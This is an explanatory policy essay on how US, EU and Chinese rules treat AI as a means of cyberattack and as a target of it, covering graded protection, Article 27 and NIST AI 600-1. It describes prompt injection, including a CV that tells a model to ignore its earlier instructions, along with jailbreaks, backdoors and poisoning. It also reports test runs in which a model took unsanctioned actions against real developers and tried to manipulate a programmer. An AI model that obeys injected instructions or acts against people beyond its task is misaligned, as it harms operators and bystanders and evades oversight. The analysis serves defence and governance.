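# AI as a means of cyberattack and as a target of it in US, EU and Chinese rules

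## Two kinds of cyber risk from AI

People can use an AI model to break into other people's computer systems, and they can also steal, corrupt or disable the model itself. A model's *offensive cyber capability* is its ability, alone or for a user, to find and exploit weaknesses in other people's systems. The *security of an AI system* is the protection of the model, its data, its code and its service against theft, tampering and disruption. Officials in the United States, the European Union and China have written about both dangers, sometimes under one heading and sometimes under two. How they group the dangers has practical consequences, because a measure against one may do nothing about the other. For example, securing a data centre does not stop a customer from using a model there to write malicious code, and a thief can still steal a model that has no hacking ability.

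### What a model can do for an attacker

The relevant models are mostly large language models, programs that developers train on vast amounts of text and computer code to produce both. Such a model becomes an *agent* when it is connected to tools so that it can run commands, read the results and choose its next step.

An intrusion usually goes through stages. The attacker picks a target, looks for a weakness in its software (a *vulnerability*), writes or obtains a program that uses the weakness (an *exploit*), gets in, stays in, and then steals or destroys something. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by a large group of experts, reports that AI helps at several of these stages, most strongly in discovering vulnerabilities and writing code. In a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, one AI system working alone found 77% of the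 vulnerabilities that the organisers had planted in real software, as well as some that nobody had planted.

Criminals get the same help. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in May, describes an exploit for a *zero-day*, a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about. It let an attacker who already had a valid password skip the second login step on a popular administration tool. The analysts had high confidence that a model had helped to find the flaw and write the exploit, partly because the script was full of textbook-style comments and included a made-up severity score. The flaw was an exception, written in by the developer, that contradicted the program's own login rule. Older automated scanners look for crashes and mishandled input, and this flaw involved neither. A language model can notice such a contradiction because it can infer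 from the code what the programmer meant.

Models also help with *phishing*, messages that trick people into giving up a password or opening a harmful file. Google's analysts saw attackers ask models for the staff hierarchy of a company's finance or security department, which lets them send plausible messages to particular people. Other attackers had models pad malicious programs with harmless-looking code. One such program checked the computer's daylight saving setting in 32 places.

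AI also affects how many attacks one person can run. As of February 2026, there was no known real attack that an AI system had carried out from start to finish, according to the *International AI Safety Report*. But by November, Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) had described a server on which a group of agents compared the code of web applications before and after a security fix, looked for the flaw that the fix had removed, drafted an exploit and ran it, with no human in the loop.

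*Uplift* is how much more an attacker achieves with a model than without one, and it is harder to establish than the model's capability. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen AI-assisted attacks climb since September. The agency found nothing new in the weaknesses the attackers exploited, and the AI agents used tools that a typical attacker could already get. But AI made the attacks faster, more thorough and cheaper. Google's figures also show an increase, with 22 zero-day exploits in August 2026 against a monthly average of 8 in 2025, though the count does not show how much of the increase is due to AI. So far, the uplift seems to be more and faster attacks rather than new kinds of attack.

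### The same skill in defence

Defenders and attackers look for vulnerabilities in almost the same way, and defenders often write exploits too, to prove that a flaw is real. Their work differs only afterwards, when defenders write a fix and attackers break in. Google uses an agent called Big Sleep to search for unknown flaws and is trying out another, CodeMender, to fix them. Big Sleep has helped to find a vulnerability that attackers were about to use, in time for Google Threat Intelligence Group to stop them. Published fixes can also help attackers for a while. The agents on the server that Google found in the autumn used them to target anyone who had been slow to install them.

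This makes misuse, the deliberate use of a model to cause harm, hard to recognise from a request alone. Attackers have told Google's Gemini model to act as a security expert and said they were auditing a device for flaws, as a real auditor might. The attack software that worried the NCSC in November began as a tool for red teaming, in which a company pays people to attack it to find its weaknesses. A developer could make its model refuse all such requests, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that this would hamper defenders. Attackers could also turn to an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run out of the developer's sight. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, put the best open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed models in cyber skill in the summer of 2026. On that estimate, refusals and account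 checks at the leading companies delay attackers' access to a given level of cyber skill by months.

David Chismon of the NCSC expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, Martin reports, because ideas for autonomous defence are not mature enough to rely on. Defenders of a hospital or a power grid also need tools they can be sure will work, while attackers can use tools that fail half the time. Even failed exploits can make work for defenders. After the makers of the programming language PHP fixed two flaws in October 2026, security staff had to check hundreds of exploits that appeared online and did not work. Help Net Security describes these as a flood of AI-written fakes.

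### What an attacker can do to a model

Training an AI model produces a very large set of numbers, the *model weights*. RAND, an American research institute, calls them the crown jewels of a developer's work because they are the result of its spending on data, algorithms and computing power. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's filters on inputs and outputs, and the developer cannot cut them off by suspending an account.

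An attacker can also act earlier, by adding corrupted material to a model's training data or to a database that the model uses later. One possible result is a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger the attacker has chosen. It is not yet clear whether anyone could do this to a leading model in practice. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that researchers have trained models to pursue simple hidden objectives. Some expect more capable models to hide more sophisticated objectives, while others think security measures will be enough to prevent this.

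In *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model will read, to turn the model against its user or operator. The attacker needs no access to the weights or the training data. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores job applications. A candidate adds invisible text to a CV telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the model may comply. Websites once had a similar weakness, SQL injection, in which a database ran what a visitor had typed into a form as if it were a command. Programmers solved that by keeping commands and data strictly apart, but this separation isn't available in a language model, which receives the recruiter's instructions and the candidate's CV as one run of text and predicts what comes next.

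For this reason, David C, a technical director at the NCSC, doubts that anyone will ever fully fix prompt injection. He compares the model to a "confused deputy", security engineers' term for a trusted program that an outsider can trick into misusing its privileges. He advises limiting the damage by giving a model that reads emails from strangers no more power over the company's systems than a stranger would have.

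Attackers also target the service itself. In 2026 Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, handled several break-ins in which intruders used up the victim's computing power and paid model allowance. Some victims were charged more than $100,000 in a day, and the worst cases reached $1 million. The intruders then resell this access, so a break-in at one company can supply the model for attacks on others.

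Many of these attacks go through ordinary software. Google Threat Intelligence Group judged in May 2026 that the leading models resisted direct compromise well and attackers were targeting the connectors and add-ons around them. That spring, a criminal group claimed to have compromised LiteLLM, a widely used program that links applications to several companies' models, in a campaign that planted password-stealing code.

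### Different questions, different tests

Testing a model's ability to attack others has little in common with testing how well the model itself withstands attack.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains how the capability test works. The institute gives a model tasks, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a self-contained target, and estimates how long each would take a human expert. It then works out the length of task at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes. In February 2026 AISI estimated that it was doubling every 4.7 months. Two newer models then beat that trend on the test tasks and came close to solving them all. AISI also tests models on simulated company networks, and a later version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on one of these in 6 of 10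 attempts. The networks had no active defenders, so the result is weaker evidence of the risk to well-guarded companies than to neglected ones.

These numbers don't measure whether an outsider could steal the model. To test its defenses, a developer needs people who will try to copy the weights, corrupt the data or insert unauthorized instructions, and the result depends heavily on who is trying. *Securing AI Model Weights*, the security company Irregular's summary of a report that its chief executive wrote with RAND, identifies 38 distinct routes to the weights. It grades attackers from opportunistic criminals up to well-funded states and defines five levels of security.

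Different people also handle the two risks. Evaluators and trust-and-safety staff try to prevent customers from misusing a model by training it to refuse, running filters that spot requests for malware, closing accounts and reserving some abilities for vetted users. Security engineers restrict who can access the weights, check where data and software come from, and limit agents' permissions. Securing the weights also helps prevent misuse, because anyone who steals them can use the model without its refusals or filters, but it doesn't stop misuse by paying customers.

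The two kinds of risk overlap more in vocabulary than in practice. A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse, and Google Threat Intelligence Group classifies one kind of jailbreak as prompt injection. Both use text that steers the model away from its instructions, but the user is the attacker in a jailbreak and usually a victim in a prompt injection. Suspending users' accounts will therefore stop some jailbreakers, but in response to prompt injection it would usually punish the victim.

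### Five cases

An incident's classification depends mostly on whether the model's offensive capability contributed to it, whether someone breached the AI system's security, and whether anyone intended harm.

| Case | Offensive capability at work | AI system's security breached | Person intending harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A criminal gets a model to write malware | Yes | No | Yes |
| A rival steals a model's weights | No | Yes | Yes |
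| Someone poisons training data | No | Yes | Yes |
| A hijacked agent attacks a third party | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A model breaks into a system that nobody told it to enter | Yes | No | No |

The malware case is misuse, even if the criminal used a jailbreak. A jailbreak is in a sense an attack on the model, but nobody took the model or its weights, and the damage was to other people's computers. Stronger security at the data centre would not have prevented it.

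A rival's theft of a model's weights would be a serious security breach even if the model could only translate text. If the rival later uses the model for hacking, that is a separate incident with its own victims. Poisoning is also a security problem, and a capability test is a poor way to detect it, because a model with a backdoor can score the same as a clean one until somebody supplies the trigger.

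A hijacked agent is harder to classify because it involves both kinds of risk. For example, a company's agent might read a web page with hidden instructions and then use the company's tools and credentials to attack a supplier. This is both a prompt injection against the company and an AI-enabled attack on the supplier. A security team that files the incident as a breach may never ask why the agent was able to attack anyone, while a misuse team looking for a malicious customer will find that the customer is innocent. Preventing such attacks requires both tighter permissions for the agent and some limit on what the model will do to outside systems, whoever appears to be asking.

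In the last case, the model broke into someone else's computers to complete its task, so there is no malicious customer to ban and no intruder to keep out. Models have at least targeted real people without being told to. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs in July 2026, and an attempt by one model to manipulate a programmer. Offensive capability makes this kind of break-in possible but does not explain why a model would attempt one. That question concerns the model's own conduct, which falls outside both AI as a means of attack and AI as a target, as people usually define them. The practical remedies borrow barriers and monitoring from security and use them to keep the model contained.

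### Three kinds of document

The texts that deal with these risks differ in legal force. In the EU the binding text is the AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four duties that Article 55(1) of the Act places on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, including reducing systemic risks and securing the model. The EU's Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European AI Office published in July 2025, is a voluntary tool for showing compliance, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025). A developer that does not sign the code must prove in some other way that it meets the same duties. The American texts come mostly from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes standards but does not enforce them. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, by Autio, Schwartz and colleagues,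 is NIST's profile of generative AI and a companion to a framework for voluntary use. NIST's draft guidelines on deliberate misuse are also voluntary. China has both an advisory text and a binding one. Its AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee first issued in September 2024, sets out risks and recommended measures but has no penalties of its own. The Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, carries penalties and binds those who run networks in China, whether or not they use AI.

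## 2019 to September 2024: China's graded protection of networks and its first AI framework

Chinese regulators had rules for defending computer networks long before they had rules for AI. The main scheme is *graded protection*, also called the multi-level protection scheme, in which an operator's security duties grow with the harm that a compromise of its network would cause. The Ministry of Public Security's *Management Rules for Multi-Level Protection of Information Security* (2007) set out the procedure, and the Cybersecurity Law made graded protection a legal duty in 2017. Officials then updated the technical standards, issuing a new baseline of security controls in 2019 and a new grading guide in 2020. The law defines network operators to include network owners, managers and service providers, so a company that offers a chatbot to the public in mainland China has to take part.

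### How an operator grades a system

The operator first decides what to grade. Under the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Classification guide for classified protection of cybersecurity* (2020), the national standard for this step, the graded object can be an information system, infrastructure such as a telecoms network, or a collection of data. A company that rents cloud computing grades its own application, and the cloud provider grades the platform it runs on.

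The operator then works out whose interests would suffer if the system broke down or someone damaged it or stole or altered its data. It considers national security first, then social order and the public interest, and finally the rights of individuals and organisations. It must also judge how bad the harm would be. The National Radio and Television Administration's *Classification guide for classified protection of broadcasting cybersecurity* (2020), which adapts the national guide for broadcasters, describes three degrees. Harm is *general* if an organisation can still carry out its main functions and the losses are low. It is *serious* if those functions suffer badly and the effects on society are fairly wide, and *especially serious* if the organisation can no longer perform them or the losses are extremely high. The two judgments together give the system a level from 1 to 5.

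| Whose interests suffer | General harm | Serious harm | Especially serious harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals and organisations | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 2 |
| Social order and the public interest | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
| National security | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |

A system that could harm only individuals and organisations never gets a level above 2, however severe the harm. The system that puts a national television channel on air gets level 4, because a hijacked broadcast would reach the whole country. The same kind of system at a county station gets level 3, and the software that either station uses to edit programmes gets level 2.

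Operators make this assessment separately for the information in the system and the service it provides, since a leak and an outage can hurt different people. They can judge an outage by the number of users or the area that the service covers, and a leak by direct financial losses and the cost of recovering the information.

### Review, filing, controls and tests

An operator can decide by itself that a system is level 1. For level 2 and above, security experts and people who know the business must review the grade, and then the authority for the sector, if there is one, must approve it. The operator also files the grade with the police, which under the 2007 rules it must do within 30 days after a new system goes into operation. For level 3 and above, the filing includes a system diagram, security plans, a list of security products and a technical test report. The police have ten working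 days to issue a certificate, ask for corrections or tell the operator to grade the system again.

Article 21 of the Cybersecurity Law, as translated in DigiChina's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2018), requires operators at every level to put someone in charge of security, guard against viruses and intrusions, keep network logs for at least six months, and back up and encrypt important data. The detailed controls depend on the level. Open Security Architecture's *GB/T 22239-2019 Multi-Level Protection Scheme 2.0 (Level 3)* lists 62 clauses for level 3 in the 2019 baseline. Their subjects include the choice of building, physical access, theft, lightning, fire, staff, construction and daily operations. The baseline has extra requirements for cloud computing, mobile internet, connected devices and industrial control systems, but none specifically for AI.

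Licensed testing bodies check that the operator has done all this. The Ministry of Public Security requires a test at least once a year at level 3 and every six months at level 4, and the police do their own inspections at the same intervals. At level 3 and above, the makers of security products and the testing bodies must have Chinese or state investors.

### Grading an imaginary chatbot

A company in Shanghai might run a chatbot with 20 million users across China, store their conversations and rent computing power from a cloud provider. The company would grade the chatbot and its databases as one system. The cloud provider would grade its platform separately and, if it followed the broadcasters' guide, would normally grade it at least as high as the systems running on it.

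Suppose a thief copied the conversations and published them. Users would face embarrassment, fraud and perhaps blackmail. Harm to individuals, however severe, gives only level 2. But with 20 million victims, the company could hardly deny serious harm to social order, which gives level 3. If an intruder altered the chatbot's answers about medicines, the result would be the same. If the chatbot went down for a day, people would lose a convenience and some businesses would lose working time. That is general harm to the public interest, which gives level 2.

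The company would probably propose level 3 for the whole service. The National Radio and Television Administration recommends that level for national and provincial mobile services aimed at the public, and sets it as the normal minimum for big-data platforms that hold large amounts of personal information and provide public services. Level 4 would require especially serious harm to social order or serious harm to national security. A reviewer could argue for it if, for example, ministries had come to depend on the chatbot.

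The company then files with the city police, puts the level 3 controls in place and hires a licensed tester every year. If it neglects these duties, the authorities first order it to correct the problem. If it refuses, or if the neglect has endangered network security, the 2017 text of the law sets a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (up to about $14,500).

### How a service can pass and still help attackers

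Suppose the company replaces its model with one that is very good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in other people's software. The users and stored conversations stay the same, so a leak or an outage would do about as much harm as before. Operators must grade a system again when its information or range of services changes in a way that could alter this harm. A more skilful model need not change either in that way, so the chatbot stays at level 3.

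Suppose a customer uses a company's chatbot to break into a hospital's records. The attack doesn't damage the chatbot, steal its data or interrupt its service, so the company can still pass its next annual test, which checks how well it has protected its own system. The hospital's system has its own grade, and its operator may have to answer for weak defences there.

This result follows from the definitions, which count harm to the interests in the grading table only when someone causes it by damaging the system that the operator is grading. The list for police inspections also has no item on what customers do with the service, although it ends with a catch-all for other matters. Inspectors check whether the grade is still accurate, whether the operator has tested itself and fixed problems, and whether its security products meet the rules.

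A model's offensive capability could still affect the grade, because its weights could be stolen. Model weights are valuable data, and the national guide allows operators to grade data separately. If a stolen copy would let a hostile group attack power stations, an operator could reasonably count the theft as harm to national security and choose level 3 or higher. The operator would then guard the weights more closely, but would have no new duty to stop a customer from using the model to attack power stations.

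Graded protection helps a little with misuse. Six months of network logs may help the police trace an attacker afterwards, and good security makes the model harder to steal. But the scheme is meant to defend networks and doesn't measure what an AI model can do, so a level 3 certificate isn't evidence that a chatbot is safe to offer to the public.

### The ban on intrusion tools

Article 27 of China's Cybersecurity Law forbids people and organisations from breaking into others' networks, disrupting them or stealing their data. It also forbids them from supplying programs or tools made specifically for these activities, or giving technical support, advertising or payment services to anyone they clearly know is engaged in them.

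The penalties are heavier than those for poor security. Under the 2017 text, the police can detain a person for up to 15 days and fine them up to 1 million yuan in serious cases, even if the conduct is not a crime. An organisation faces a fine of 100,000 to 1 million yuan, ten times the range for an operator that neglects its network. Anyone with a criminal conviction under these provisions is barred for life from working in network security management or key network operations jobs.

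The Criminal Law covers more serious cases. Article 285, as given in China Daily's *Amendment VII to the Criminal Law of the People's Republic of China* (2015), punishes breaking into a computer system to take data or control it illegally with up to three years in prison if the circumstances are serious, and three to seven years if they are extremely serious. It also covers people who supply special tools for such break-ins. Under Article 286, on sabotage, a person who deliberately creates or spreads a computer virus faces up to five years in prison if the consequences are serious, and at least five if they are especially serious, according to China Daily's *Criminal Law of the People's Republic of China* (2015).

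These provisions clearly apply to a criminal who gets a chatbot to write malware and then uses it. They also apply to anyone who sells a program built to steal passwords, whether or not a model wrote it. It is harder to say whether they apply to the company that supplied the chatbot.

### Whether the ban reaches a general-purpose model

The Supreme People's Court's *Interpretation Concerning Applicable Law in Handling Criminal Cases of Endangering Computer* (2011), issued jointly with the country's top prosecutors, describes three kinds of "special" tool. The first two get past a system's protections without authorisation, one to obtain data and the other to take control. The third covers other tools "especially designed" for illegal intrusion, control or data theft.

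The definition seems best read as covering only tools specially for intrusion, which leaves out a model that also writes essays and repairs software. Taken literally, the descriptions by function could include an AI agent that can exploit vulnerabilities. But they explain what counts as a tool specially for intrusion, and the word "other" in the last category suggests that the tools listed before it are specially designed too. The wider reading would also be hard to limit, because software for testing a company's defences gets past protections as well, and a program usually cannot check whether its user has permission.

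The wider reading would also make almost any popular model a criminal matter, because a public chatbot would pass the law's thresholds within minutes. These thresholds make sense for a seller of password-stealing programs. Supplying a special intrusion tool counts as serious once 20 people have received it, or five if it can steal login details for online financial services. Illegal income of 5,000 yuan, about $700, is also enough.

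A developer who adapted a model for break-ins and sold it for that purpose would be much easier to prosecute. The rule could apply to the adapted model, or to the program that links a model to hacking tools, even if the original model was for general use. In doubtful cases, the court must have a department responsible for computer security, at the provincial level or above, examine the tool. This examination could test a model's offensive capability, but only after the tool had led to a criminal case.

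A developer could also be liable for knowingly helping criminals. The Supreme People's Court sets a separate threshold for supplying programs or tools to people the supplier clearly knows are breaking into systems, and this threshold does not require the tool to be special. The court also treats a person as an accomplice if they knowingly provide server hosting, technical support or similar help and illegally earn at least 5,000 yuan from it. A company that discovered a customer was a criminal group and kept serving it for the money could therefore be liable, even if its model had many innocent uses.

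Knowing that some unidentified customers must be criminals is probably not enough to make a company liable. The developer of an open-weight model will rarely learn who is using it. The knowledge requirement gives companies an incentive not to monitor their users closely, since they may learn something that makes them liable. Neither Article 27 nor the criminal provisions require a developer to test a model for offensive capability before release.

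Article 10 of the Cybersecurity Law comes closer to such a duty. It requires anyone who provides services through a network to take technical and other necessary measures to prevent cybercrime, among other things. A regulator could use this to argue that a chatbot company needs filters against requests for malware. But the article sets no standard for which measures are enough, and none of the penalty clauses in the 2017 text refers to it.

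In January 2026 the Ministry of Public Security proposed a broader ban in a draft law on cybercrime, which Nie (2026), in *New PRC Cybercrime Law Heralds Digital Iron Curtain*, expects China to enact by late 2027. Article 14 would forbid people to make, sell, provide or use tools that are specifically for cybercrime or that can evade official supervision. Nie argues that the police would no longer have to prove criminal intent, and that the ban would cover virtual private networks and encrypted messaging. The draft may change less for general-purpose models with hacking skills, because it bans tools for what they can do only if they can evade supervision, such as real-name registration and internet filtering. Tools for other cybercrime must still be specifically for that purpose.

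The draft would also require people who look for flaws to get permission from the authorities or the network's operator before probing a system graded level 3 or above, and to notify the police five working days before an authorised test. This could slow down defenders who use AI to search for vulnerabilities, while criminals would presumably ignore the requirements.

### How Framework 1.0 sorts the risks

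The advisory *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024), from China's technical committee for cybersecurity standards (TC260), covers AI both as a means of cyberattack and as a target of it. The first version, dated 9 September 2024, is usually called Framework 1.0. TC260 is also responsible for the national grading guide, as shown in another translation of that guide, Code of China's *Classification guide for classified protection of cybersecurity* (2020). The lawyer Dehao Zhang points out in *China* that the framework is not a national standard.

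TC260 divides the risks into those inherent in the technology and those that come from its use. The inherent risks include most of the ways to attack an AI system. Attackers may steal or alter a model's parameters, insert a backdoor, poison the training data or mislead the model with *adversarial examples*, inputs crafted to make it give wrong answers. They may also exploit flaws in the software around the model or use up its computing resources. Other inherent risks, such as bias and made-up answers, need no attacker.

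The committee classes the use of AI for cyberattacks as an application risk. It says attackers can use AI to find and exploit vulnerabilities, crack passwords, write malicious code, send phishing emails, scan networks and manipulate people. It warns that AI makes attacks easier to carry out and harder to defend against.

Offensive capability appears again among the application risks, under the misuse of dual-use (civilian and military) technologies. Alongside nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, the committee mentions AI that designs "cyber weapons" able to find and exploit vulnerabilities automatically across many targets. It doesn't distinguish this from an ordinary cyberattack. A criminal's automated ransomware campaign could fall under either risk, which matters because the committee recommends different measures for each.

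### Which countermeasures are concrete

The framework ends with a table that matches the risks to technical measures. The main measures for the two dangers are as follows.

| Risk | Technical measure | How concrete it is |
|---|---|---|
| Theft, tampering and adversarial attack | Adopt secure development standards that remove as many flaws as possible | Does not specify a standard or a control |
| Poisoned training data | Use accurate data from legitimate sources and filter out bad data | A clear task, but with no way to tell when the data is clean enough |
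| Attacks on computing infrastructure | Build and run computing platforms safely, without interruption | Mostly an aim |
| Weaknesses in the supply chain | Track flaws in software and hardware and repair them promptly | Something a company can do and an inspector can check |
| Use for cyberattacks | Protect the running model from interference and tampering | Addresses a different danger |
| Misuse of dual-use technology, including cyber weapons | Limit the service to users' real needs, remove features open to abuse and trace end use | Useful, but without criteria for what to remove |

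The committee put attacks that use AI and attacks on AI into separate categories. But in the entry for cyberattacks, it answered the first kind with a measure suited to the second, even though a customer can ask a chatbot for malware without tampering with it.

A more charitable reading is that a jailbreak interferes with a model, so making a model harder to jailbreak also makes some misuse harder. But this does not help when the model has not been trained to refuse such requests, or when an attacker successfully poses as a security auditor. The committee recommends the same measure against false information and unlabelled AI content, so it may have meant it as a general safeguard for everything under the cyberspace heading. For all the application risks, the table also lists broad policies such as stricter management of some AI systems, better tracing of AI services and public education.

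The measures against dual-use misuse would do more against cyberattacks. For example, a company whose agent can scan outside networks could withhold that ability from customers who don't need it. A developer who treated malware as a tool for crime might still apply these measures, because the table also recommends them against criminal uses of AI. But the measures cover cyber weapons in less detail than other weapons. The advice on tracing end use and the advice on keeping sensitive material out of training data both give nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles as examples, and neither mentions exploits or malicious code. Removing such code from training data might also make a model worse at defensive work.

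The guidelines for particular groups contain some of the firmest advice. Developers should encrypt data, configure the training environment securely, test models in a *sandbox* (a closed-off environment) and be able to return to an earlier version of a commercial product. Service providers should report security incidents and vulnerabilities to the authorities. Their contracts should also let them end a service early if they detect misuse, which is the clearest measure in the framework against a malicious customer. But this works only if providers monitor for misuse, and TC260 does not describe what to look for. It asks developers to test safety and security regularly, but not to test whether a model can break into other people's systems.

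China's more detailed AI rules of the time focused more on content than on cybersecurity. CSET describes a 2024 standard for generative AI services that lists more than 30 risks and sets specific procedures for checking training data and model outputs, including answers about Chinese politics and history. A later draft national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, addressed some cybersecurity concerns, but its main purpose was to keep models from producing content that the Communist Party objects to.

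One proposal in Framework 1.0 could have led to a check on capability. TC260 suggested registering AI systems whose "computing and reasoning capacities" reach a certain threshold, along with systems in particular industries, and requiring that they be protected throughout their life cycles. A more capable model need not change anything under graded protection, but under this proposal it could bring its developer under closer supervision. DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024) interprets the proposal as meaning that only such systems would need official assessment and approval before going on the market. But TC260 did not set the threshold, and general reasoning ability is at best a rough guide to skill at hacking. The law firm also points out that the framework sorts risks by type without ranking them by severity. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety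 Governance Framework 2.0*, the committee addressed that gap in the September 2025 version. CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2025) records the first mention of AI in the law itself a month later.

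## July 2024 to January 2025: NIST puts both risks in one category, then drafts separate misuse guidance

Six weeks before the Chinese committee TC260 published Framework 1.0, NIST published a list of AI risks that put cyberattacks using AI and cyberattacks on AI in one category, whereas the Chinese framework would separate them. The list is in the generative AI profile by Autio and colleagues (AI 600-1), which President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required NIST to write. The order also called for guidelines on testing powerful models, which led to a second document, AI 800-1, on deliberate misuse.

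### One category for two risks

One of the profile's 12 risk categories, Information Security, covers both risks. Its definition includes "lowered barriers for offensive cyber capabilities", such as automated ways to find and exploit vulnerabilities, and an "increased attack surface", meaning that generative AI gives attackers more places to attack. Attackers may put a system out of service, or steal or alter its training data, code or weights.

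In their longer discussion, Autio and colleagues distinguish two primary information security risks. On the use of AI in attacks, they cite reports that language models could already find some vulnerabilities and write code to exploit them. They add that skilled attackers might build AI assistants that advise them on avoiding detection and gaining more privileges inside a network. On attacks against AI systems, they describe prompt injection and data poisoning, and note that merely querying a closed model can reveal undisclosed information about it.

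NIST's Generative AI Profile doesn't explain why the two risks share a heading, but it describes information security as a mature field with standard practices for offence and defence. A sensible reason to group the risks is that the same specialists would often understand both.

Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons have their own category, although the evidence for that risk was weaker at the time. Autio and colleagues cite research in which language models gave people planning a biological attack little more help than a search engine would. Biden's order had listed automated cyberattacks alongside these weapons as examples of what makes a model dangerous, so NIST had a precedent for giving hacking ability equal rank. The choice was probably deliberate, since Autio says in GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Says Risk Management is Central to Generative AI Adoption* that the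 risks were carefully differentiated to avoid overlap, though many are related.

A footnote in the profile suggests sorting the 12 categories further into technical risks, misuse by humans and risks to society. It puts the whole Information Security category under misuse. That label fits a criminal who asks a chatbot for malware, but not an attacker who takes the chatbot offline, because that attacker isn't using the model.

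### Counting the actions

The shared label would matter little if the advice under it separated the two risks. The profile lists 212 suggested actions, each tagged with the risks it addresses, and 51 have the Information Security tag. These 51 can be sorted by their wording, without using the other tags or the headings.

An action counts as protecting the AI system if it names a threat to the model, its data, its suppliers or its service, or a safeguard against such a threat. It counts as addressing AI's help to attackers if it names a dangerous capability, malicious use or a safeguard against misuse. Some actions do both. An action does neither if it is general management that would suit almost any risk or is about something else.

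Measure 2.7 has a separate column because it is the part of NIST's framework that covers testing the security and resilience of AI systems. Seven of its nine actions have the tag.

| Kind of action | All 51 | Measure 2.7 only | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protects the AI system | 12 | 5 | "Regularly assess and verify that security measures remain effective" |
| Measures or limits help to attackers | 5 | 0 | Check that systems "properly handle queries that may give rise to inappropriate, malicious, or illegal usage" |
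| Does both | 8 | 2 | "Verify fine-tuning does not compromise safety and security controls" |
| Does neither | 26 | 0 | "Enumerate organizational GAI systems" (generative AI systems) for an inventory |

The five protective actions under Measure 2.7 are ordinary security work. A company looks for threats such as backdoors and stolen weights, compares its defences with industry practice, chooses metrics such as the number of unauthorised access attempts, tracks how quickly it acts on recommendations, and checks that its defences still work.

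One of the two mixed actions is about *fine-tuning*, or training a finished model further on new data, which can weaken the model's refusals as well as its security controls. The other is about red-teaming and is the only action under Measure 2.7 that mentions attacks on other people's systems. A single red-teaming exercise is supposed to cover malicious code, phishing, prompt injection, data poisoning and attempts to copy the model. A company could concentrate on prompt injection, which threatens its own product, and still report that it had done the exercise.

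Even the part on malicious code is about how well the system resists abuse. A red team that gets a chatbot to write malware has shown that the safeguards failed, but not that the malware works or would help a criminal more than tools already on sale.

Some of the classifications are debatable. An action on getting around safety measures counts here as a limit on help to attackers, because this is usually done with a jailbreak. An action on monitoring for "cyber risks" counts as mixed, because the phrase could mean either danger. If the eight mixed actions count on both sides, 20 actions deal with protecting AI systems and 13 with misuse, so the profile leans towards security, but not overwhelmingly.

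The numbers also don't measure how much each action would achieve. Under one of the five actions on help to attackers, before developing a highly capable model, a company would plan to test it periodically for offensive cyber capabilities. That could take more work than several of the security actions combined.

The largest group does neither. Ten of its 26 actions are about handling incidents or shutting systems down. They would be useful after a theft of model weights or a wave of AI-written malware, but they don't help a company tell the two apart. For example, the suggested contents of an incident report include the system, the date and the impact, but not whether attackers used the AI system or attacked it.

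### Where the shared label makes a difference

All five actions that deal only with help to attackers also have the tag for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and none of the 12 security actions does. A reader could therefore find most of the advice on offensive capability by looking for actions with both tags. Autio and colleagues seem to have treated hacking ability as one of several dangerous capabilities when they wrote the actions, even though their categories put it with the security of AI systems.

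But 21 of the 31 actions with the weapons tag don't have the Information Security tag, and some of these would apply equally to hacking. They include setting minimum thresholds for approving a system's release, arranging independent evaluations in proportion to the risk, protecting whistleblowers, and writing down foreseeable illegal uses. A developer that followed only the Information Security tag would find advice to test for offensive capability and to have a plan for halting development, but not the advice on release thresholds. It might therefore have test results without having decided which results would be unacceptable.

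A separate category for cyberattacks might have prevented this, but some of the gaps look more like careless tagging. An action on reducing representational bias has the Information Security tag, but actions on new ways to measure "offensive cyber" risk and on red-teaming for model extraction don't. The action on keeping spare copies of data and model weights is tagged only for harmful bias. These errors affect both kinds of risk, so the shared label can't fully explain them.

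The public working group behind the profile concentrated on governance, testing before release, disclosure of incidents and *content provenance* (tracing where text or an image came from). That explains why several actions tagged Information Security are about provenance and have little to do with hacking. The effect on safeguards depends on how companies use the list, but a security department that received all 51 actions would find few that involve examining what the model could do to others.

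### A draft about misuse alone

*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) is the second public draft of AI 800-1. It comes from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, the part of NIST that worked on the safety of advanced models. Its guidelines are mainly for the original developers of *dual-use foundation models*, which are large general-purpose models that are, or could easily be made, very good at tasks that could seriously threaten security or public health.

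A model fits this definition even if its safeguards keep users away from the dangerous abilities. Under the American draft, better hacking ability is itself a reason for more testing and stronger safeguards, whereas a chatbot under China's graded protection could become much better at hacking and keep the same level.

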